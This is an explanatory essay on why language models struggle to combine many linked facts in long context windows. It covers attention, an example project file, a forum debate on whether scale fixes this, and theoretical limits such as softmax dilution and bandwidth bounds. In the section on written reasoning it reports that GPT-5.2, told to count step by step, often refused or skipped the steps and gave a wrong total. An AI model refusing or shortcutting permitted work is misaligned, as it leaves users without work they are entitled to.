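# Managing complexity in long context windows: why it lags context length, and whether scale and engineering close the gap

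## Context windows and the work done inside them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can process at once, including both the user's input and the model's reply. In late 2022, a typical window held a few pages. Today's leading models can take in a text longer than *War and Peace*. Whether they can work with hundreds of connected facts scattered through a text of that size is much less settled.

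### Tokens, weights and attention

Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that ratio, 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, about one and a half times the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

The prompt and the reply share one context window. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, an application that has a window of 8,192 tokens and reserves 1,500 for the answer can supply at most 6,692. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists what else takes up space besides the user's question, namely standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, tool results, and any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

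What a model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. These do not change while the model processes a prompt, so a document pasted into the context window is available only for that request. For the next request, other software has to store the document and supply it again. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text on which the model was trained.

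Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to connect one part of a text with another. At each token, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is, then blends in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. It repeats this through many layers, each working on the output of the one below. Suppose a prompt contains the line "billing timeout: 30 seconds" and ends with a question about billing's timeout. When a well-trained model processes the question, it gives that line a high score and draws in the 30. If the prompt also contains a dozen similar lines, some of the blended information may come from them.

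The stack has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out before it produces its next token. A model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reading it back in its window, but this reasoning also uses up tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 output tokens. The reasoning used up the whole limit, leaving no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

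### From four thousand tokens to a million

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096 tokens in late 2022, according to Alderson's *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal*. In a table by the research institute Epoch AI, the first 100,000-token window dates from July 2023 (Claude 2) and the first 200,000-token window from that November (Claude 2.1). Google previewed Gemini 1.5 with a million tokens in February 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time. OpenAI reached 1,047,576 with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. In March 2026 a million tokens became generally available on two Claude models, and a very long request now costs no more per token than a short one, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the company's current flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000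 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

Epoch AI estimates that the ten longest context windows available at each date grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 50. Its data stop in June 2025, and the trend has not continued among the leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of two million tokens in May 2024, and Meta claimed ten million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Yet the newest models named in *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have windows of about a million. Cost may be part of the reason. When Belcak and colleagues served three open models from rented hardware, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

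### One file, three questions

A company might keep a 100,000-token project file about its computer systems. The first 60,000 tokens are 400 entries, one for each service (a program that other programs rely on). Each entry lists the service's owner, its settings and the services it needs to start. The other 40,000 tokens are meeting notes and dated amendments. An engineer pastes the whole file into a model's context window and asks a question.

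She might ask how long billing waits before it gives up on a request. A single line in the billing entry answers that.

She might ask how many services have no named owner. To answer, the model has to check all 400 entries and keep a correct tally. No single entry is hard to check, but one mistake makes the total wrong.

Or she might ask in what order to restart the services behind the monthly report after a power cut. According to the entries, reports need billing, billing needs login and the database, and login needs the database, so the order would be database, login, billing, reports. But a March amendment moved login from the database to a staff directory, and a June amendment made the database fetch its password from login. The correct order is therefore directory, login, database, billing, reports. Anyone who misses only the March amendment will find that login and the database each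 need the other to start first. Missing both amendments gives the original order, which looks sensible but is months out of date.

The input is always 100,000 tokens long, but the load varies. The load is the number of linked facts that the model must use together. It is one for billing's timeout. The owner count involves 400 facts, though only the tally links them. The restart order depends on only seven passages (five entries and two amendments), but a mistake about any of them can cause mistakes about the rest.

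A model can fail at binding, which means attaching each value to the right item. The 30 seconds belong to billing, for example, while a service named billing-test might have 90. It can also fail at state tracking, which means keeping the current value of something correct through a series of changes. Login needed the database until March, for example, and has needed the directory since. Counting-Stars, one of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues use, tests for such errors by scattering 32 marked numbers through a long text. In one version, some of the numbers are wrong at first and corrected later, so a model that copies every number it finds will fail.

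Interference is the loss of accuracy caused by similar or outdated items. After March, the file still contains the old login entry, worded as confidently as the amendment that replaced it, and billing-test is still next to billing. Interference can cause a wrong answer even to the timeout question, which has a load of one.

Qin and colleagues describe the differences between such questions with three measures. Evidence scope is the share of the context that the answer requires. Evidence dispersion is how widely the required passages lie scattered. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on an earlier one. Their own illustration of depth is a question about which of two films came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*. The two release years are separate look-ups, neither of which has to wait for the other, and the comparison comes after them, so the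 depth is two. With plausible lengths for the passages, the project file comes out like this:

| Question | Evidence scope | Evidence dispersion | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing's timeout | 0.02% | None (one passage) | 1 |
| Services without an owner | 6% for the owner lines alone, 60% for whole entries | Wide (the first 60,000 tokens) | 2 |
| Restart order | 0.7% | Wide (early entries to late amendments) | 6 to 8 |

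The owner count has a depth of only two because the 400 look-ups do not depend on one another. Most of what makes the count laborious is the number of operations, which scope captures and depth does not. For the restart order, depth captures most of the difficulty that scope misses. Less than one percent of the file matters, but the engineer's question mentions only the monthly report. The reports entry shows that billing matters, the billing entry shows that the database and login matter, and only the March amendment reveals that a staff directory exists.

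The exact depth depends on whether finding an amendment counts as a separate step. Real questions are ambiguous in the same way. When Qin and colleagues had two AI models work out the reasoning steps for 6,550 of them, the models assigned the same depth in only 65.6 percent of cases. The measures are rough, but among questions of the same length, Qin and colleagues found lower scores where scope, dispersion or depth was greater. *Beyond Context Length* concerns questions about documents, and a similar pattern appears in software work. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a set of programming tasks, agents did worse on tasks with more dependent repairs even when the prompts were about equally long.

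How much work a longer file adds also depends on the question. If the company doubled to 800 services, finding billing's timeout would still take one line, while the owner count would take twice as many entries. The number of possible pairs to check for clashing settings would grow from 79,800 to 319,600. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes tests of these three kinds, in which the information needed stays constant, grows in proportion to the input, or grows with its square. GPT-5 handled longer inputs well when it had one fact to find, but its performance fell faster, and at shorter lengths, when it needed nearly every entry or pair.

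### Why effective context length has no single value

Performance is often poor well before a model's window is full, so researchers use "effective context length" to mean the longest input at which a model still reaches a set score on a given task. Raschka distinguishes it from the maximum length a model accepts, the lengths it was trained on and the length of an actual request. Those three are properties of the software, the training run and the request, respectively, whereas effective length depends on the task and the required score.

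*Needle Threading* (2024) gives each model several effective context lengths, including one for finding a single item, one for finding ten, and one for following a thread of five linked items. For most models at the time, these lengths were far shorter than the advertised window.

A model's effective context length can vary widely with the task. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models still reach 80 percent accuracy, averaged over a test of story comprehension and a test in which the model must retrieve one passage from a conversation that also contains one distractor. For the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimate was about 877,000 tokens. With seven distractors instead of one, the same model scored above 80 percent only at 8,000 tokens, so interference shrank the effective length about a hundredfold. The larger figure is partly extrapolation, because Epoch AI fitted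 a straight line to the scores and the story test stops at 192,000 tokens. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro managed only about 26,000 tokens on the same measure, and the difference between versions may be due as much to the measure as to a month's progress.

The pass mark depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. An engineer looking up timeouts might accept one error in five and check an occasional value by hand. That error rate would be too high for the restart order, and a stricter pass mark gives the same model a shorter effective length.

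### Three meanings of "scale"

"Scale" can refer to several different changes to a model or to how it runs, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. People who say that scale will close the gap between window length and effective length do not always specify which change they mean.

Scale may mean more parameters or more training. A model with more parameters usually has more or wider layers, so it can do more computation on the context before writing each token. More training may mean more text, longer documents, or tasks that reward using distant facts. Raschka notes that longer training sequences expose a model to more distant relationships but do not guarantee that it learns to use every position equally well, because the text must contain such relationships. In the project file example, this kind of training might teach a model to check for amendments before relying on an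 entry.

The remaining meaning is more computation at answer time. The weights stay the same, and the model writes a longer chain of thought or makes several attempts. For example, it could list each service with its current requirements, strike out the ones that an amendment has replaced, and then put the services in order. GPT-6 Astra has a reasoning effort setting for this, which runs from low to max. However, some gains from extra output are less interesting than they look. When Verma raised Qwen3-8B's output limit on the mathematics problems from 8 tokens to 1,024, with reasoning mode off, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 93.18 percent simply because the shorter limits had cut the answers off.

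A new commercial model may combine more parameters, different training and longer reasoning, so a better score on a long-context test seldom shows which change helped. Outsiders can vary the reasoning effort setting on a single model, but they can rarely find two commercial models that differ only in parameter count.

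## The dispute over whether the limit will last

Both sides accept that models cannot yet use everything in their context windows well. They disagree about whether that will change and what it would take. Much of the debate took place in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers and interested outsiders discuss the field, and some of the same people resumed the argument in 2026.

### Byrnes and the newcomer test

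In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that language models would become very useful tools, but that current methods would not produce AI able to work independently across most fields. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was also pessimistic, but for a slightly different reason. He described the problem as an inability to deal with "a lot of interconnected layered complexity in the context window".

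Byrnes had in mind someone building a company or a large piece of software, who gradually collects ideas about who is responsible for what, which constraints apply, and which parts of the system depend on which. None of this is on the internet, so a model cannot have learned it in training and has to get it from the context window. The more of it a task requires, the more Byrnes expects models to struggle, "now and forever". His prediction therefore depends more on the amount of unfamiliar, linked information than on the length of the prompt, and a short prompt full of such information might be harder for a model than a longer one full of familiar material.

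Byrnes also gave a rough test for telling such tasks apart. In it, an employer takes Alice off a project and replaces her with Bob, a clever generalist who knows nothing about it. Byrnes expects future models to manage the task, however long it takes, if Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a quick look at her notes. He thinks models will keep failing at the task if Bob would need weeks to learn the project. He uses the same distinction to explain why models excel at competitive programming, where the problem statement contains nearly everything a solver needs, but do less well on a company's old and peculiar code.

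Byrnes thinks people are worse than models at taking in unfamiliar detail over seconds or minutes, but that they keep improving over days, weeks and months, with no obvious ceiling. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about five hours to get through the project file from the previous section, and a model finishes far sooner. But an engineer who has worked there all year knows without looking that login moved to the staff directory in March. For Byrnes, a model is always in Bob's position, because reading the file doesn't change its weights.

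Ruthenis doubted that many real projects are clean enough to hand over in this way. Even when one is, the person working on it may not know that, and has to judge at each step what to keep and what to discard. If Alice leaves the March amendment out of her notes, for example, Bob will restart the services in the wrong order. So a task that looks easy to hand over may still require somebody to understand all of it. Another participant was unsure that the distinction mattered much, since models that can do only the tasks Bob could take over might already speed up AI research significantly.

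### A horizon that moves at a price

Ruthenis thought he and Byrnes were describing the same problem. Ruthenis called it staying on target across "long inferential distances", that is, keeping a clear picture of a task after it has become far more complicated than the patterns a model learned in training.

He had expected models that write long chains of thought to learn a compact general method for thinking productively for as long as a problem required. Instead, OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 each seemed to him to have a fixed limit on how long it could reason productively, and extending that limit took another round of scaling. He expected the same of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. He thought more training would let them work somewhat longer, but the computation required would grow steeply, perhaps exponentially.

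Ruthenis predicts longer horizons, so they alone are not evidence against this view. Evidence against it would be horizons that lengthen without a large increase in resources, or on work unlike anything in training. A stronger claim of his has held up poorly. *A Bear Case* states that models are still about as terrible at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough. In July 2026, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished in 14 hours a programming task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

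### The case that models are improving

In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, tried to identify where he and Ruthenis disagreed. Both thought models most needed long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. Kokotajlo thought models had probably been gaining it for several years and would continue to. One reason was the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He expected the skills to carry over to new work if developers built many varied training environments. Ruthenis also expected some carry-over, but only enough to produce agents with a fixed horizon, which might be brittle.

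In a separate thread, a user called lc recalled that around 2021 some people had called limited context a key bottleneck that AI might never overcome, and that the idea fell out of favour when companies extended windows to 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. lc thought people had dropped it too soon, because models still had no equivalent of human long-term memory and lc had not seen much improvement.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, appears to have written a reply that accepts part of this. According to the reply, the length of text that models could process deeply, rather than just retrieve small chunks from, was substantially less than 200,000 tokens, but models were quickly getting better at long agentic tasks. If poor use of context is what holds them back on such tasks, models that improve at them must be using their context better.

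Another commenter pointed out a gap in the inference. Some long tasks are lists of steps in which each step needs only the result of the one before, and a model can improve at those just by making fewer serious mistakes. A model that ruins the task at one step in a hundred has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. If the error rate drops to one in a thousand, the number rises to about 690, even though each step still needs only the previous result. Other tasks require a model to remember and learn from everything it has done so far. The commenter's example was Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Anthropic's model played a video game, got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times.

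A similar worry arose about METR, a research organisation that measures AI progress by how long tasks take skilled people. One of its hour-long tasks was to write a decoder for some example files, and a model could plausibly fit all the files in its window. Fixing a bug in a large program might also take an hour, but only for an engineer who already knew the program. Tasks that take people the same time can therefore require a model to handle very different amounts of information.

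Some failures on long tasks may come from poor reasoning or planning rather than limited memory, and more context would not fix those. One participant observed that a person's working memory is far smaller than most models' context windows. A model would easily beat a person at memorising 100,000 tokens, but the person might still do better on a fairly small project with many different steps.

### Could a model simply read everything?

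If people gain their advantage from months of familiarity, one answer is to put a record of those months in the model's context window. Suppose a worker reads and thinks about 40,000 tokens a day. A month comes to 1.2 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra can take in, and three years to about 44 million.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that there was no reason his industry could not make contexts of 100 million words "today", which he compared to what a person hears in a lifetime. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* argues that very long contexts could provide a route to continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its main training. The argument relies on windows growing longer and on models making better use of what is in them. Epoch AI also expects obstacles, because longer training runs slow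 down research and very long contexts will be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms. Window growth has stalled among the leading models at less than a hundredth of Amodei's 100 million words, so the argument now depends mostly on models making better use of their windows.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, doubts that longer context windows will be enough. He does not dispute that Anthropic could build a window of 100 million words, but thinks that using it might be extremely expensive. Because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a session with ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much computing power. By that rule, 100 million words would take well over 10,000 times as much computing power as a million tokens. His deeper objection is that models do not effectively use the million tokens they already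 have. He thinks that removing irrelevant text helps, but that reasoning well over much longer contexts may require a different model design.

Amodei's remark is about how much text a model can take in, while Byrnes is talking about what the model can do with that text. A window of 100 million words would therefore not by itself prove Byrnes wrong.

### What they said in 2026

Byrnes has since hardened his position. In the comments on his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he repeats the phrase about interconnected layered complexity and says real understanding has to be in the weights. He concludes that even a textbook in the context window would not teach a model a truly new subject. One commenter objected that models can now do eight hours' worth of software work in an unfamiliar codebase, which surely involves some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who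 had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks without learning anything new.

That reply makes his view hard to test with ordinary programming tasks, because training data could explain almost any success. A fairer test would use material the model cannot have seen, such as a private codebase or an invented set of rules.

A commenter called Alex agreed that current models are bad at continual learning but thought continued scaling could plausibly fix it. A model can write explanations for its own later use, and reinforcement learning can reward the ones that help. Alex also questioned how much new learning a model needs. Automating AI research, for instance, might require little, because the relevant mathematics and engineering are already in the weights.

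Greenblatt came to expect faster progress. In April 2026 he wrote Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), which describes models completing projects that would take people months to years. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30 percent.

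Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests for its own work, run them, and fix whatever fails. A model that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes has no built-in limit on how long it can work, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before. Ruthenis expects the opposite, though Greenblatt limits his claim to software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

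Those may be exactly the tasks that pass Byrnes's newcomer test. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post argued that a giant team of people who each knew little about the project could do much the same work. When the job is to recreate an existing program, each person could pick a failing test, look at how the original behaves, make the fix and leave. The commenter proposed measuring a task by how long each person would have to stay on it if there were unlimited people. By that measure, a project of many months might count as a few days or a week.

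Greenblatt broadly agreed, but added that models are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in the complex state of a project, provided someone has written it down reasonably clearly. Byrnes could accept this for the first few minutes or hours, but he would deny that it holds for what takes a person months to absorb.

Greenblatt's own trials do not settle the dispute. On his smaller research projects, the biggest obstacle was poor taste and judgement, which he thinks are improving more slowly than general ability at agentic work. On the large software projects, his agents often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. These mistakes look like trouble managing complexity, but a lack of long familiarity with the project is unlikely to be the whole cause if a newcomer can spot them.

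### Where the predictions differ

The most direct test is to raise the load while keeping the length fixed, for example by asking questions about the same 100,000-token project file that link two facts, then ten, then fifty. Byrnes's view implies that accuracy will fall, especially if the connections are unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy depended only on length, his explanation would be wrong. But a fall would not show that the limit is permanent, since Greenblatt and Alex both accept that today's models have it.

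Byrnes expects heavy, unfamiliar loads to trouble language models of any size. Ruthenis expects each generation to handle somewhat more, but with steeply rising computation, while Alex thinks scaling could plausibly be enough. To test whether the limit is permanent, researchers have to compare models that differ in size but not in training, and record how much computation each increase in manageable load required. Steady gains from modest increases in computation would be evidence against Ruthenis's view, and against Byrnes's too if the gains held for invented material.

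Predictions about agents differ most for work full of unfamiliar dependencies. Two jobs might each take an experienced insider one day, but a newcomer could take over one after a short briefing and need weeks to learn the system behind the other. Byrnes expects models to keep doing much worse at the second job. If Kokotajlo is right that skills carry over from varied training environments, the difference should shrink. Both views are compatible with models succeeding at ever longer jobs of the first kind.

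The remaining disagreement is about the remedy. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better use of stored notes and long contexts will make a modest form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without changing the weights. It also gives an example of notes misleading a model, in which Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei has said continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither said in these remarks whether the weights would change.

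Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats the problem as one of managing context. Byrnes thinks managing context cannot work for deep understanding. One commenter takes a middle position, having long shared Byrnes's doubts about learning from context alone but found that they led to poor predictions. The commenter now leans towards betting that occasional small updates to the weights, perhaps based on the model's own reasoning, will be enough. Researchers could test these views by giving one copy of a model a year of a company's records as searchable notes, training another copy on the same records, and then asking each to restart the services.

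## Theoretical limits on combining information across a long input

Mathematical work on transformers offers several explanations of why a model that accepts a million tokens might fail to combine facts scattered among them. Making the model wider or deeper eases some of these limits, having it write out its reasoning eases others, and one seems to come mostly from the training data.

### How attention spreads out

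An attention layer converts its relevance scores into weights with a function called softmax. For each token, softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the token's score, then divides by the sum of these results over all tokens, so the weights add up to one. Suppose one token holds the answer, and the other n − 1 are distractors that all score m points lower. The distractors' own score cancels out of the fraction, and the relevant token's weight is

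eᵐ / (eᵐ + n − 1)

With m = 10, eᵐ is about 22,000. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets a weight of about 0.96, so the layer passes on its content nearly unchanged. Among a million tokens, it gets about 0.02, and nearly everything the layer passes on comes from distractors. To keep the weight at 0.9, eᵐ must equal 9(n − 1), which requires an m of about 9.1 at 1,000 tokens and 16.0 at a million. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required m by about 2.3.

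Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores has a ceiling that does not rise with the input length, n. Past some length, every token's attention weight must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n.

They also measured the gap by running a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which search the text in parallel. The gap averaged 5.7 points across the heads in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 points in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. By the formula above, a gap of 5.8 gives one token at most 8 percent of the weight in a file of that length, while a gap of 14.8 could give it 72 percent among a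 million tokens. So a typical head in these models cannot single out one token even in a short file, but the heads with the largest gaps might do so in a very long one.

The formula treats all distractors alike, but in real text a few near matches can reduce the right line's weight far more than length alone. Most tokens in the project file have nothing to do with billing's timeout and could score 20 points below the right line. A million of them would then take about 0.2 percent of the weight. But if a dozen similar timeout lines scored only 2 points below the right line, they would cut its weight to 38 percent.

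Attention can also fail without spreading out. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. Dilution explains only part of this decline. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes networks that read only the highest-scoring item, which removes dilution. They were still right on only 36.3 percent of sets of 4,096, because the scores contained small errors, and when thousands of items have similar scores, a small error is enough to put the wrong item on top.

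### Needing several tokens at once

Suppose an answer requires k tokens with equally high scores. Ten such tokens with a 10-point lead together get 18 percent of the attention weight among a million tokens, while a single one would get 2 percent. But each of the k tokens can get at most 1/k of the weight, and the head outputs an average. An average works for finding the share of services without an owner if it is precise enough to distinguish 37 in 400 from 38. It is useless for finding the restart order, because each requirement has to stay bound to its own service.

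Replacing softmax solves half of this problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. The k relevant tokens then each keep a weight of about 1/k, however long the text becomes, but they still share one output.

Real models have other ways around this limit. Different heads can fetch different tokens, and later layers can combine the results. A model can also multiply its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. A lead of c points then becomes c × ln n, and the relevant token's weight becomes nᶜ / (nᶜ + n − 1), which approaches 1 as the text gets longer if c is greater than 1. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that this logarithmic rate is the right one in a simplified model. Weaker scaling gives all the tokens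 nearly the same representation, and stronger scaling stops them from exchanging information. This result supports the scaling already used in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a variant in which each head learns its own multiplier.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) assumes that tokens lie at random around the search target, so a longer text contains closer lookalikes. Under that assumption, logarithmic scaling is not enough, and the scaling has to grow as a power of n. The right correction therefore depends on what the extra text contains. Adding minutes from unrelated meetings to the project file would add mostly background, while adding another 400 service entries would add lookalikes.

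Dilution applies to every pass through any standard transformer, including each step of written reasoning. Wider layers can produce larger score gaps, and extra heads allow more separate searches. The theorem shows only that dilution eventually outweighs these gains, which may not happen until well beyond a million tokens.

### How much can cross the middle of a text

Once attention has found the right tokens, enough of their content still has to reach the point where the model writes its answer. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Lost in Transmission* that this flow of information is what limits current models. They describe it with an abstract model called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

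A BAPO splits the input at any point into an earlier and a later part and limits the information that can pass between them. As in a transformer, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, the earlier part is processed without access to the later part. Information crosses the split in two ways. The first is a summary of the earlier part, computed without access to the later part, whose size in bits is the prefix bandwidth. The second is a set of individual tokens from the earlier part, selected using the later part, whose number is the attention bandwidth. Computation on either side of the split is unlimited. A problem is "BAPO-easy" if some fixed pair of bandwidths is enough for inputs of any length, wherever they are split, and "BAPO-hard" if the bandwidth must grow with input length.

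Looking up the billing service's timeout in a long file is easy. Suppose the input is cut into an earlier part and a later part. The question comes after the file, so it is always in the later part. If the billing line is there too, no information has to cross the cut. If the line is in the earlier part, the later part can retrieve the value by attending to one token, with no summary of the earlier part. This holds whether the file lists 400 services or 400,000.

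Determining whether more than half of the services have a named owner is hard because a summary of the first part of the list must record exactly how many owners it contains. If a list of 400 entries is split in half, the first half could contain any number of owners from 0 to 200. Suppose the second half contains 110. Then 90 in the first half make 200, which is not a majority, but 91 make 201, which is. For any two counts in the first half, some second half would produce a majority with one but not the other, so the summary has to distinguish 201 cases. That takes eight bits, plus about one more each time the list doubles. Picking out individual entries helps little. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary must keep growing even if the number of entries picked out grows almost as fast as the list.

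A small change to a problem can make it hard in this sense. Finding one earlier number that adds up to a target with the last number is easy, because the last number determines what to look for. Finding two earlier numbers that together with the last add up to the target is hard, because neither is recognisable without the other. Comparing two strings is easy even though every token matters, because a single mismatch shows that they differ. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network is hard. Much of the restart question is hard in the same sense, because later amendments determine which earlier entries matter.

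Eight bits is tiny compared with the thousands of numbers that a large model computes for every token, so the theorem about majorities alone gives no reason to expect trouble with 400 services. That prediction comes from an added hypothesis that trained models, however large, can accurately pass on only a small, fixed amount of information. Schnabel and colleagues do not know what would cause this limit, but they speculate that low bandwidth may help a model generalise in ordinary language while making it worse at exact work on the whole input.

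*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies an idealised class of transformers whose solutions carry over from short inputs to longer ones. It proves that in some of these transformers, the number of bits that must pass from the first half of a text to the second is only proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. That would be enough to count owners exactly but too little to check whether two long halves are identical, which reverses the BAPO ranking of the two problems.

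### What happened when models tried these problems

Schnabel and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to GPT, Claude and Gemini models without reasoning modes, using 100 examples at each length. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems as the inputs grew. On the hard ones, even the large models did no better than guessing at a length of 200. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, but accuracy on the hard problems fell for all of them.

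The pattern also held in more realistic tasks. Models were much more reliable at finding the one negative hotel review in a collection than at telling whether most of the reviews were positive. They also struggled to follow a chain of variable assignments in code, a simple case of the network problem.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 fell to chance on the hard problems by about 100 items but compared strings almost perfectly. This fits the BAPO ranking better than the rival one, at least for short inputs. It also counts against the idea that models fail simply because an answer depends on the whole input, since the answer to a string comparison does too. But none of these tests measures bandwidth directly, and something else the hard problems share could explain the failures.

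### The price of reasoning in writing

Schnabel and colleagues also prove that written reasoning can make any hard problem easy, as long as a computer can solve it. The model imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer, by writing out the machine's memory after every operation. Each step then needs only two bits of summary and three tokens of attention. The proof shows that a suitable series of steps exists, but it may be impractically long.

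In practice, reasoning helped a lot. OpenAI's o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 reasoning tokens. Other models improved only modestly when they reasoned within a limit of about 250 words.

Tomlinson and colleagues then proved that if every step has a fixed bandwidth, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length for finding majorities, for the problem with two earlier numbers and for checking network connections. But if each entry names exactly one other, a model can follow the chain with one token per hop, regardless of how many other entries the file contains. By this account, doubling the project file should roughly double the reasoning needed to count owners, but would not increase the reasoning needed to follow a chain of the same length.

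GPT-5.2 behaved much as the theory predicts on problems of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect at every setting, and its token use rose roughly in line with the number of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far less efficient. On two of the problems it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 items, and its accuracy on the majority problem still fell to about 75 percent.

A model may not use a good method even when one exists. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count step by step in its reply, it often refused, or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total.

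Because the computation attention requires grows quadratically with length, doubling both the file and the reasoning would take about four times as much computation. That is a large increase, but quadratic growth is much slower than the exponential growth Ruthenis thought possible. He was also concerned with the computation needed for training, whereas this is the computation needed to answer.

### One look-up that depends on another

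The number of layers matters even when a model has to combine only two facts. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies questions in which the result of one look-up determines the next, such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" In the project file, an engineer might ask who owns the service that billing needs.

"On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture" proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably answer questions like "Who owns the service that this service needs?" once the lists of services and owners are long enough. The proof models the layer as three people. Grace knows which service each service needs, Faye knows who owns each one, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message of limited size but cannot talk to each other, because a single layer reads both lists at the same time.

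Grace can tell Xavier that billing needs login. Faye does not know that login matters, so her message has to let Xavier work out the owner of any service. With n services and n possible owners, that takes n × log₂ n bits. The layer can carry only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's list, where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs and p is the number of bits in each number.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 66,048 bits. From around 5,300 services, it can't avoid getting some questions wrong. At 10,000 services with randomly assigned owners, it must get at least 17 percent wrong.

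A wider layer raises that threshold. A second layer removes this obstacle, since it can search the list of owners after the first has found login. The model can also get around it by writing "billing needs login" before answering. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for multiple layers. They also prove that for long enough chains of look-ups, the number of steps a single layer must write out grows at least with the square root of n.

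In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the argument to deeper models. For any fixed number of layers, they constructed a chain of look-ups that the model cannot follow unless its width grows as a power of the input length. A model with one more layer can follow the same chain at a small width, as can a model that writes out the steps. Their proof needs no unproven assumptions and establishes that depth matters, but it does not show that any real model has too few layers. For two layers of the size in the example above, it guarantees failure only for prompts of about 10¹²³³ tokens.

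Peng and colleagues also point out that the n × log₂ n figure assumes the owners are random. If one person owned everything, Faye could say so in a few bits. In general, the number of bits needed depends on how unpredictable the list is. A model that already knows how a familiar system usually fits together may need to carry forward only the exceptions. This may be one reason unfamiliar detail would be harder for models than familiar material of the same length, though nobody in this line of work has tested the idea on Byrnes's examples.

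### Long chains in a single pass

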